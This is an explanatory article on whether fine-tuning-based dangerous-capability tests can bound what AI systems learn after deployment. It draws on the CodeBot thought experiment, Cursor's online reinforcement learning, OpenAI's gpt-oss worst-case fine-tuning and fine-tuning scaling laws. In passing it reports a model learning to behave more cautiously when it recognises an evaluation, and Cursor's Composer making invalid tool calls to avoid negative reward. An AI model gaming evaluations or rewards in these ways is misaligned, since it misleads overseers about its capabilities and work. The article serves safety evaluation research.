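# Can fine-tuning tests bound what an AI system will learn after deployment?

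## Why does learning after deployment undermine a test done before it?

Before releasing an AI model, developers and outside evaluators test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a biological weapon. In some of these tests, known as fine-tuning-based elicitation, evaluators train the model further on the dangerous task to find out how well it could perform that task. They can treat the result as a ceiling if the model stops learning at release, because ordinary use should then not make it better at the task than a determined effort to teach it did. But some AI systems now keep learning from experience while people use them, which researchers call continual learning, and in time such a system may learn from far more examples than the evaluators had.

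### Weights, training and loss

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable.

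Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are, so lower is better. If the model gave the true token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats if the model was certain of the true token, about 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and about 2.3 if it gave it one tenth. The loss on a task is the average over its tokens. A lower loss doesn't guarantee success at the task, because a model can get steadily better at predicting each line of a program and still not produce one that runs.

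Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, starting from the weights that pretraining produced. In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with a right answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. Reinforcement learning does not require right answers. The model makes an attempt, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more common. GitHub, whose Copilot product suggests code edits, says one advantage of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to know the correct next edit in advance.

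### From a test score to a ceiling

Developers do not put skills into a model one at a time, so they find out what it can do only by testing it, and "sometimes not even then" (*Declare and Justify*, 2024). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, explains that a dangerous-capability test measures what a model could accomplish itself or enable a particular person to accomplish. These tests usually cover hacking, bioweapons design and manipulation. Separate tests measure whether the model is inclined to do harm. Evaluators set tasks that stand in for the real danger, score the model on them, and compare the score with a level they treat as dangerous. The safety margin is the gap they leave between the score and that level to allow for later gains.

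The easiest way to run such a test is to prompt the model, but a low score then has several possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, it may refuse to use the skill because its developer trained it to refuse, or it may answer in a form that the scoring does not recognise. Fine-tuning on worked solutions removes much of this ambiguity. If a model still cannot write exploits after a few rounds of training on exploit-writing, its low score probably was not due to refusal.

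Even the fine-tuned score is a lower bound, because somebody with better methods might get a higher one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about evaluations in general, and adds that safeguards therefore have to go beyond the measured level by an unknown margin. An upper bound is a level that the system's capability will not exceed, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Turning the score into an upper bound requires the extra premise that nobody will get more out of the model after release than the evaluators got before it. The same paper states a version of this premise for misuse, where evaluators have to outperform potential attackers at finding and exploiting ways to do harm.

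The premise is at least arguable for a frozen model, whose weights do not change after release and which carries nothing from one session to the next. Suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells no fine-tuning service. Its evaluators can retrain the model, strip out its refusals and bring in specialists, while an attacker can only send it prompts, so the evaluators can plausibly get more out of the model than the attacker can. But a system that keeps learning after deployment can break the premise with no attacker involved. The evaluators would then have to outdo everything the system learns from over its whole time in use.

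### Where the learning happens

A system that learns after deployment can differ from the one that was tested, and how it differs depends on where it stores its experience. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels and uses one notation for all of them. A session is one continuous conversation, and a turn is one exchange within it. The system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s*, denoted *z*ₛ,ₜ, consists of its weights, its stored memories and the conversation so far. Given an input *x*, the system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*). In a frozen system, the state is *z*₀,₀ at every turn of every session, so the distribution depends only on *x*. Evaluators and users therefore sample from the same distribution, which is why test results apply to the deployed system.

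In-context learning departs least from the system that was tested. During a session, the system accumulates information in its context window (the text it can take into account at once) and responds differently as a result. For example, a coding assistant whose user explains the team's naming rules will follow them for the rest of the conversation. When the session ends, the window empties, and the next session starts from the state that the evaluators tested. A system can still learn a lot within one session. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model now, could hold roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes optimists' hope that windows will grow large enough to hold six months of work experience, which would remove any need to update weights.

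Storage-based learning persists after a session ends. The system writes to an external store, such as a memory file, a document index or a library of saved procedures, and reads from it later. Its behaviour can therefore change even though its weights are the ones the evaluators tested, because it now answers the same question with notes from earlier sessions in its input. Such memory features are already in wide use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives some reasons why they came first: they are comparatively cheap, and people can inspect and undo them.

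Parameter-based learning changes the model's weights or, in some designs, the architecture of the agent built around the model. The system then does not return to its tested state when a new session starts, unless somebody rolls it back. Much of this is still research. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes one 2026 example, a Google Research method that gives a model a scheduled offline phase for moving what it learned in use into its long-term weights.

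The levels can coexist in one product. Storage-based and parameter-based learning can also run separately for each user or feed a single shared system, which greatly affects how much work the system learns from. An assistant with a separate memory for each customer can draw only on that customer's work, while an assistant with shared weights learns from every customer's.

There is some disagreement about whether the first two levels should count. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations the model already has, whereas weight updates could form new ones. If that is right, a long conversation is less likely than a weight update to push a model past a capability ceiling, but the claim is uncertain. The broad definition is safer here because a bound on capability has to hold however the model improves. Pacchiardi and colleagues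 do exclude one-off fine-tuning runs that a user starts deliberately and new versions that the provider releases, since neither involves the continuous, automatic adaptation they are concerned with.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Fazl Barez, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier worked through an imaginary case in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). (He reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights, because a harmful document can be deleted from a document store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.) In his example, evaluators test an assistant called CodeBot before release and find that it refuses to generate malware, has limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes and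 is released to users.

If CodeBot is frozen, users work for months with the same model the evaluators tested. The developer eventually trains a second version on their feedback and tests it before release. If CodeBot learns continually, its weights update as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so after six months they differ from the weights the evaluators tested.

The update rule behind such a system can be very simple. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which offers a suggestion that the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on those keypresses. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion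 is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. Training therefore pushes the model towards suggestions that people accept at least a quarter of the time, and towards showing nothing otherwise. (The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated.) The purpose of the code appears nowhere in the formula. A suggestion that completes a sorting routine and one that completes an exploit earn the same 0.75 if the user presses the key.

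CodeBot's test result goes out of date as CodeBot learns from its users. Some of them are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and learning from their sessions makes CodeBot better at exploitation, though nobody intended it. As an invented example, suppose the evaluators had fine-tuned CodeBot on 2,000 worked exploits, which raised its success rate on a set of test vulnerabilities from 10% to 30%, and had taken 30% as the ceiling. Suppose also that security researchers supply 100 useful corrections a day. CodeBot reaches the evaluators' total on day 20, and after 180 days it has learned from 18,000 examples, nine times as many as the evaluators used. The 30% figure was accurate for the model they had, but the test alone can't establish whether CodeBot's success rate is now 32% or 80%.

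Barez describes two other kinds of change, which threaten an upper bound less than growth in the skill itself does. Users often push back when CodeBot refuses something, and most of those who do are legitimate, so a model trained on user satisfaction gradually refuses less. That would invalidate a test of refusals, but it would not by itself invalidate a fine-tuning test, provided the evaluators had already trained the refusals away and measured what the model could do without them. CodeBot might also come to recognise the style of formal evaluations and act more cautiously during them, which is mainly a problem for anyone relying on later retests.

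A system can also lose abilities after deployment. Neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities as they acquire new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and Pacchiardi and colleagues list loss of capability among the ways continual learning can go wrong. If CodeBot spent six months on web design, it might be worse at exploits than it was on release day. An upper bound set before release would still hold in that case. The worry is that nobody chose what CodeBot would work on, so it could instead have spent those months on tasks that made it better at exploits.

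CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the real systems closest to it give it only partial support. In January 2026 Barez himself judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off. Two months later, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) described something fairly close to it in a narrower product, a coding agent whose weights Cursor adjusts using billions of tokens of user interactions per cycle. Cursor produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as often as every five hours. It runs each checkpoint through its own test suites before release, so the agent could be called a rapid series of frozen models. However, those suites check for regressions in quality, and the post mentions no test for dangerous capabilities. At the fastest pace, Cursor would have produced about four newer checkpoints by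 the time a day-long test finished.

The same post describes learning that nobody wanted. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor noticed and fixed the problem. Because Composer learned a bad habit rather than a dangerous skill, this supports only the part of the CodeBot story about how live feedback can teach a system things its developer did not intend. Cursor's reported improvements were also fairly small. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Neither figure is evidence about hacking ability.

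### What an extrapolation would have to do

Evaluators can't fine-tune a system on six months of use by its whole user base, but they can try to predict what would happen if they did. The examples, compute and time they use for fine-tuning are the evaluator budget, and those the system uses to learn after release are the deployed learning volume. The natural procedure is to fine-tune on several amounts within the budget, plot performance against the amount (a learning curve), and extend the curve to the deployed volume. The extrapolation factor, which is the deployed volume divided by the largest amount tested, was 9 in the invented example above.

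No published study appears to have used a pre-release curve to predict the later capability of a system that learns in deployment, then checked the prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues list as an open question whether such a system's capabilities can grow indefinitely and, if not, what their extreme values are. They also object that current fine-tuning tests don't account for what a particular system will experience after the test. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from frozen models that researchers fine-tuned in the laboratory. That evidence has to show how much the evaluators' training data differs from what a deployed system would learn from, and whether a curve fitted to results from the first can predict performance after learning from the second.

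## How much do evaluators fine-tune, and how much would a deployed system learn from?

How far a fine-tuning test's results must be extrapolated depends mostly on whether the deployed system learns from one user or from all of them. With plausible numbers, the extrapolation factor is near 1 for a single user and above 10,000 for a large customer base. The factor is harder to work out for a real product because developers publish few figures and use different units when they do. In one of the few fine-tuning tests with a detailed public write-up, OpenAI trained a model on 264 hacking challenges. Cursor's Tab feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. The ratio of these two figures, about 1.5 million, means very little because a hacking challenge takes many steps of reasoning and tool use, while a Tab request is one guess at a programmer's next edit.

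### Examples, tokens, compute and time

The most natural way to measure the amount of training is to count examples or, in reinforcement learning, episodes, each of which is one scored attempt at a task. A model can attempt the same task many times, so there can be more episodes than tasks. If an evaluator lets a model try each of 264 challenges 100 times (the 100 is an invented figure), the model gets 26,400 episodes but only 264 different tasks. Which count matters depends on whether the model needs more practice or more varied tasks.

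Counting tokens gives a long debugging session more weight than a one-line edit, but it doesn't measure how much a model can learn from each token. A coding agent might read 50,000 tokens of source code, change two lines and receive a single reward at the end, whereas a worked solution supplies a right answer for each of its tokens. A model may therefore learn much less from a billion tokens of user sessions than from a billion tokens of worked solutions.

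Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It largely determines the financial cost and can be used to compare quite different training methods, but it is a poor measure of how much new material the model has seen. An evaluator who makes ten passes over the same data uses roughly ten times the compute of one pass without adding any examples.

Calendar time matters because an evaluator can't buy more of it. A tester with a month before release cannot train a model on a software flaw that somebody will publish half a year later, but a deployed system may well come across it. Even so, a day is not a fixed amount of work. In an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company describes "dots", always-on agents that run on its Astra model. An agent like that could get through far more tasks in a day than an assistant that waits for its user to type.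 (Whether it also learns from them is a separate matter.)

The extrapolation factor can be 2 when measured in compute but 1,000 when measured in distinct examples, so evaluators who want a cautious bound need to estimate it in all four units.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune however they like. OpenAI could not take the weights back after release, so testing only the model as released would have missed much of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

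The evaluators imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not report spending that much itself. To simulate this adversary, the evaluators used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. In one stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. They then trained it further on each dangerous domain.

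In biology, the model trained on a mix of public, internal and synthetic datasets and learned to use a web browser better. In cybersecurity, it trained on the 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden piece of text. These came from school-level, college-level and uncategorised sets. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. Stopping that way suggests they ran out of useful data before they ran out of compute, since more passes over the same challenges had presumably stopped helping.

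The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared them with those of o3, an older closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The cyber training raised scores on the professional exercises by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning and ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

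It isn't clear whether the cyber result was flat because the model couldn't learn much more or because it had too little to learn from. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses rather than ignorance of hacking. The model wasted time on long-running commands, used its tools badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. They were not surprised that a little specialised training made no great difference, because the model had already been through extensive general training. If they are right, another 264 exercises would probably not have changed much either. But they also list the small size and limited variety of their training data among the study's limitations. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no real "zero-days" (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about).

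This ambiguity matters more for a system that keeps learning. Even without hacking exercises, a coding agent in daily use gets a lot of practice at managing its time and using its tools, the two skills that limited gpt-oss's performance. It is uncertain whether such practice carries over to hacking, and the test could not settle this because its cyber training consisted entirely of hacking exercises.

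The study's main text also gives no count of training steps, tokens or days for either domain. It includes a chart of a biology score rising over one training run, but to extrapolate from it, an evaluator would need to know how much training the horizontal axis represents.

### What developers report in 2026

Most testing doesn't go as far as the gpt-oss study did. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, written around 2025, a former OpenAI employee argued that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it was doing so. A commenter who had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled that everyone expected it to include fine-tuning eventually, and was sad that this still wasn't the norm almost three years later.

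The gpt-oss study is the kind of test that post recommends, but OpenAI had a special reason to run it because it was about to make the weights public. A developer that keeps its weights private has a similar reason if its own product will keep training the model after release.

Published figures for task-specific fine-tuning in 2026 are hard to find, whether from developers or government institutes. Two of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside a new model) describe a less demanding approach, which is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safeguards. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) reports using an earlier helpful-only snapshot for expert red teaming and some automated biology tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports testing a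 helpful-only version on influence operations and finding that it fell well short of running a campaign by itself.

A helpful-only version is comparable to gpt-oss after Wallace and colleagues had removed its refusals but before they trained it on biology or hacking. The chemical and biological tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 include expert red teaming, a tabletop exercise and several automated tasks, but no fine-tuning on the dangerous tasks themselves. When evaluators do no such fine-tuning, they use zero task-specific examples, so the extrapolation factor is undefined and there is no curve to extend.

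One of the Mythos 5.1 tests does measure learning from experience, but in the context window rather than the weights. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for some unknown property, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. In the ordinary version, it had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In another version, Anthropic also gave it reports on eight attempts by an older model, with their scores, and raised the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in this version, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the reports because the time and token limits also rose. Eight attempts is also far less experience than an assistant with a memory file might build up in a few months.

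Developers have a decent excuse for not measuring every ceiling, because once a developer assumes that a model has reached a threshold, a higher score on the same test changes little. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and protects it accordingly. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", above "High", for cybersecurity. A ceiling matters for the thresholds that a developer believes its model has not reached. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below that threshold, partly because the model showed poor strategic judgement and had few original ideas. If the model kept learning in use, someone would have to show that those weaknesses would last.

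### Tests that give the model too few tokens

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by setting its inference budget too low. This budget limits how many tokens or turns the model may use on one attempt, during which its weights don't change. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular raised these limits far above the usual level on a selection of their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

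In these tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *S*(*B*) is the success rate with a budget of *B* tokens, and *B*₀ is a smaller budget that the evaluators have already tried, then

*S*(*B*) ≈ *S*(*B*₀) + *k* log₂(*B*/*B*₀),

where *k* is the gain per doubling. (The formula has to fail eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.) AISI offers a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so *k* would be about 5.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have recorded 5%, and couldn't have guessed the 30% without some estimate of *k*.

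Evaluators who fine-tune on a small amount of data are in much the same position. The parallel is only suggestive, since AISI's experiment did not change any model weights. AISI also cautions that it tested only cyber tasks, and that results from METR, which also evaluates models, suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

Small token budgets used to be sensible, because older models soon stopped making progress and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI dates the change to around November 2025. Evaluators who kept the old limits after that would have underestimated newer models without noticing. A fine-tuning budget could become too small in the same way if newer models make better use of additional examples, though nobody seems to have published a check of this.

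### Which products learn from use

Cursor has published the clearest accounts of a product that updates its weights from use. Jain reported in September 2025 that, for Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the reinforcement learning toolkit RLinf, called this the first successful use of reinforcement learning to improve a live service. Jain described the approach as unusual, since most other providers trained on fixed datasets and released a new model every few months.

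Those 400 million daily requests measure traffic, including times when Tab showed nothing, and Jain does not say what share went into training. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle, which could repeat 1,752 times in a year. If each cycle used 2 billion tokens (an assumption, as Cursor says only "billions"), the yearly total would be about 3.5 trillion. Much of that would be of little use for learning. Jackson and colleagues say that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make any progress. Cursor may have changed its methods since March 2026.

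Other companies sell tools for doing something similar. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns production data into fine-tuning data. For instance, if a support agent edits the model's suggested reply, the edit becomes a training signal, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. Datawizz describes the service as "configurable, not always-on," so one customer might retrain every night and another twice a year. It gives no data volumes.

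General-purpose chatbots seem to learn mainly through context and stored memory. According to Transformer, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, gives a commercial reason in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: customers trust a model more if it works the same way today as it did yesterday. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* includes a complaint that the leading labs are throwing away their most valuable data. These are general remarks about the industry, not documentation of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so they don't rule out exceptions.

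For a memory-only system, counting everything in the store would tend to overstate how much the system can draw on at once. The store can keep growing for years, but the model can use only the part that the system retrieves and fits into the context window. Ten thousand saved sessions help with a task only to the extent that the system retrieves the relevant few when they are needed.

The public figures for OpenAI's cyber test and Cursor's two products leave most of the comparison blank:

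| Unit | gpt-oss cyber training | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples or episodes | 264 distinct challenges; number of attempts not given | Over 400 million requests a day; share used for training not given | Not given |
| Tokens | Not given | Not given | Billions per cycle |
| Training compute | Not given; the imagined adversary had a seven-figure dollar budget | Not given | Not given |
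| Calendar time | Not given | One training step every 1.5 to 2 hours | One cycle about every 5 hours |

No row has a usable number for both OpenAI's test and a Cursor product, so nobody outside these companies can calculate a real extrapolation factor from the table.

### One user or ten thousand

Assumed numbers can still show what the factor depends on. Suppose that evaluators fine-tune a coding assistant on 10,000 examples before release. Afterwards each user gives it 50 tasks a day and corrects the results, on 250 working days a year. If *u* is the number of users whose corrections reach the same system, the extrapolation factor after a year is

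(*u* × 50 × 250) / 10,000 = 1.25*u*.

An assistant that learns separately for each customer has *u* = 1 and learns from 12,500 episodes, only a quarter more than the evaluators used. If 10,000 users feed one shared system, it learns from 125 million episodes, 12,500 times as many as the evaluators used. Some cases fall in between, such as a version for a single organisation, which Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring.

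| Who the system learns from | Episodes in a year | Extrapolation factor | Time to pass the evaluators' 10,000 | Cost of matching at $10 an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 12,500 | 1.25 | 200 working days | $125,000 |
| An organisation of 200 | 2.5 million | 250 | 1 working day | $25 million |
| 10,000 users, pooled | 125 million | 12,500 | About 10 minutes of an 8-hour day | $1.25 billion |

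The $10 is roughly what AISI paid on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. It is a crude estimate of the cost of an episode, because an ordinary coding task could cost much less to run, and the figure leaves out the cost of training on the results and of paying experts to correct them. Still, evaluators could plausibly afford to match a single user's year of episodes, which would cost far less than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary. They could not match the pooled system's year, which would cost $12.5 million even at 10 cents an episode.

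The pooled case is similar in scale to what Cursor describes. If each task took 20,000 tokens, 125 million tasks would total 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 3.5 trillion for a year of Composer.

Changing the other assumptions moves the factor a good deal. If the evaluators had only 264 examples, as in OpenAI's cyber test, it would be about 47 for one user and about 473,000 for the pooled system, counting every deployed task as a new example. On the other hand, most coding work has little to do with hacking. If one task in a thousand had any bearing on it, the pooled system would have 125,000 relevant episodes, still 12.5 times the evaluators' total, while the single user's assistant would have about a dozen. (How to judge relevance is a question about the kind of data, not the amount.)

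Separate learning does not guarantee a small factor, though. The single-user figure assumes a person who can check only so many results in a day. If that person ran 20 agents at once, each completing 50 tasks a day and learning from automatic tests instead of human corrections, and all 20 shared one memory, the account would produce 250,000 episodes in a year, for a factor of 25. Evaluators would have to guess before release how many agents each customer would run.

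## How does performance grow with the amount of fine-tuning data?

Fine-tuning on more examples usually lowers a model's loss with diminishing returns, and a power law describes the decline well once the model has seen enough data. Below that amount, each doubling of the data helps more than the one before, so an evaluator with a small budget can badly underestimate what a large amount of data would do. The amount needed for a power law to fit well depends on the model and the task. Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of frozen models, and curves for reinforcement learning may look different.

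### The basic power law

For one model learning one task from *D* examples, the power law is

*L*(*D*) = *A*/*D*^β + *E*.

*L*(*D*) is the loss on test examples that the model did not train on. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain after unlimited data. *A*/*D*^β is the excess loss, which more data can remove. *A* sets its size and β sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers find all three constants by fitting the formula to experimental results.

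If β is 0.2, ten times as much data leaves 63% of the excess (because 10^−0.2 ≈ 0.63), and halving the excess takes 32 times the data. The pooled assistant in the earlier example had an extrapolation factor of 12,500, which would leave 15% of the excess its evaluators measured if β is 0.2 and 62% if β is 0.05.

Moving the floor to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(*L* − *E*) = log *A* − β log *D*,

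which is a straight line with slope −β on a log-log plot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the line is straight only after the floor has been subtracted, and that different experimental conditions can produce different slopes, so the law is a local description and not a universal theorem. Subtracting the floor is awkward in practice because nobody can observe *E* directly. An evaluator has to estimate it together with *A* and β, often from points that are nowhere near it.

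Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, established this form for language models. They pretrained their own models, with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters (weights), and fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation with up to 25 million examples. The formula fitted perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) well across model sizes and fine-tuning methods. They also checked it on held-out results, though these used at most 25% more data than the largest amounts in the fit.

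Other researchers have since reused the formula, usually for modest purposes. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate constants for each subject area to help decide how much data from each to include in training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits a curve to runs with 4 million to 64 million tokens of task data and restricts its use to that range. To bound what a system will learn after deployment, an evaluator would have to use the curve far outside the range it was fitted to.

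### How model size and training method change the curve

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a formula that covers model size and data together. If *X* is the number of parameters in the model, their joint law is

*L*(*X*, *D*) = *A*/(*X*^α *D*^β) + *E*,

where α plays the same part for model size as β does for data. They compared it with an additive law, *A*/*X*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*, in which *B* is a separate constant for the data term. The multiplicative version had an average held-out error of 0.0048 on English-German translation, against 0.0079 for the additive one. When *X* stood for the amount of pretraining data instead, the two were practically tied. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports a separate comparison on every domain of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the multiplicative law fitted better there too.

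The choice between the additive and multiplicative laws affects the estimated ceiling on performance. Under the additive law, a small model keeps the *A*/*X*^α part of its loss however much data it gets. Under the multiplicative law, enough data takes a model of any size to the same floor, and tripling *D* always leaves a fraction 3^−β of the loss above that floor, whatever the model's size. An evaluator could then estimate β on a small model, using less compute, and apply it to a large one. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the joint law fit poorly when they extended it to their 16-billion-parameter model, particularly for translation into Chinese. They attribute this to having only four smaller sizes to fit and to an unstable pretraining run.

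O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the return to data on newer models. The three work at the company Baseten and used datasets from its customers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task, and the percentages were nearly the same at all three sizes. That agrees with the multiplicative law, at least over a threefold range of data. (They also fine-tuned models of up to 235 billion parameters, but didn't vary the amount of data for those.)

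The difference between the two tasks is more worrying for extrapolation. If the floor were zero, the 20% drop from tripling the data on the leasing task would imply a β of about 0.20, and the 8% drop on the security task a β of about 0.08. With 12,500 times as much data, the model would then keep 15% of its loss on the leasing task and 49% on the security task. The true floors are presumably above zero, but O'Neill and colleagues did not estimate them for the data curve. They could not have done so reliably from three points, because the formula has three constants and can fit almost any three points that fall at a slowing rate. They conclude that post-training "has no single such law" of the kind known from pretraining.

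The fine-tuning method may also change the slope. Zhang and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. β was often much higher for full fine-tuning, so an evaluator who used LoRA to save money might measure too shallow a slope for a system that updates all its weights in use. However, the LoRA runs used 8,000 to 100,000 examples and the full runs started at 100,000 or a million, so some of the difference in β could come from the amount of data instead of the method. O'Neill and colleagues found that, at 5,000 examples, LoRA typically recovered 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 comparisons, which makes it the safer choice for estimating a ceiling.

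### Counting data on the horizontal axis

The same curve can have compute on its horizontal axis instead of tokens. If *D* is counted in tokens and training takes ζ arithmetic operations per token, the compute is *C* = ζ*D*. Substituting *D* = *C*/ζ into the power law gives

*L*(*C*) = *A*ζ^β/*C*^β + *E*.

The exponent stays the same, and only the constant in front of it changes. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) uses this conversion to compare two fine-tuning methods on Qwen models, one of which needs about a third as many operations per token. In that comparison, the method with fewer operations allowed more training for the same compute, but the slopes of the two curves were very similar.

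Converting between examples and tokens is harder when the examples vary in length. Trained tokens per example differed by a factor of around 20 across the four datasets that O'Neill and colleagues used, and this variation explained most of the difference in final loss between the datasets. Within a single dataset, examples and tokens rise together, so their experiments can't show which of the two drives the improvement.

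Repeated passes over the same examples are a poor substitute for new ones. When O'Neill and colleagues trained repeatedly on 5,000 examples, the loss on unseen examples reached its minimum after about two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. For the same total amount of training, using 10,000 fresh examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. *D* should therefore count distinct examples. An evaluator with a few hundred dangerous examples can't match the results of a larger dataset just by training for longer.

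### Pre-learned data and the slow start

The power law has an obvious fault at the left-hand edge of the plot. As *D* approaches zero, *A*/*D*^β grows without limit, but a pretrained model has a perfectly finite loss on a task before anyone fine-tunes it. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fixed this by adding a term to the denominator:

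*L*(*D*) = *B*/(*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*.

*B* is a constant that adjusts the starting loss, and *E* and β mean what they did before. *D*ₗ is the "pre-learned data size", which represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. With no fine-tuning, the loss is *B*/*D*ₗ + *E*. Because *D*ₗ is added to *D*^β, the equivalent number of fine-tuning examples is *D*ₗ^(1/β), not *D*ₗ. Fine-tuning on that many examples halves the loss above *E*.

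To test the formula, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction-following tasks. They used dataset sizes that doubled from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, and ran each setting three times. On a log-log plot of performance against dataset size, the curves began almost flat and grew steeper, which they called the pre-power phase, and then became roughly straight, which they called the power phase. Earlier research had mostly missed the pre-power phase because its smallest datasets had around 100,000 examples, by which point the models were already past that phase.

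The rectified law fitted these curves with an average error of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.036 for the older law. In this comparison the older law had an extra exponent around the whole expression, so both laws had four constants to adjust. The errors measure how well each law fitted existing data points, not how well it forecast new ones. However, Lin and colleagues proved that the older law's curve can never get steeper on a log-log plot, so no choice of constants could have made it fit well.

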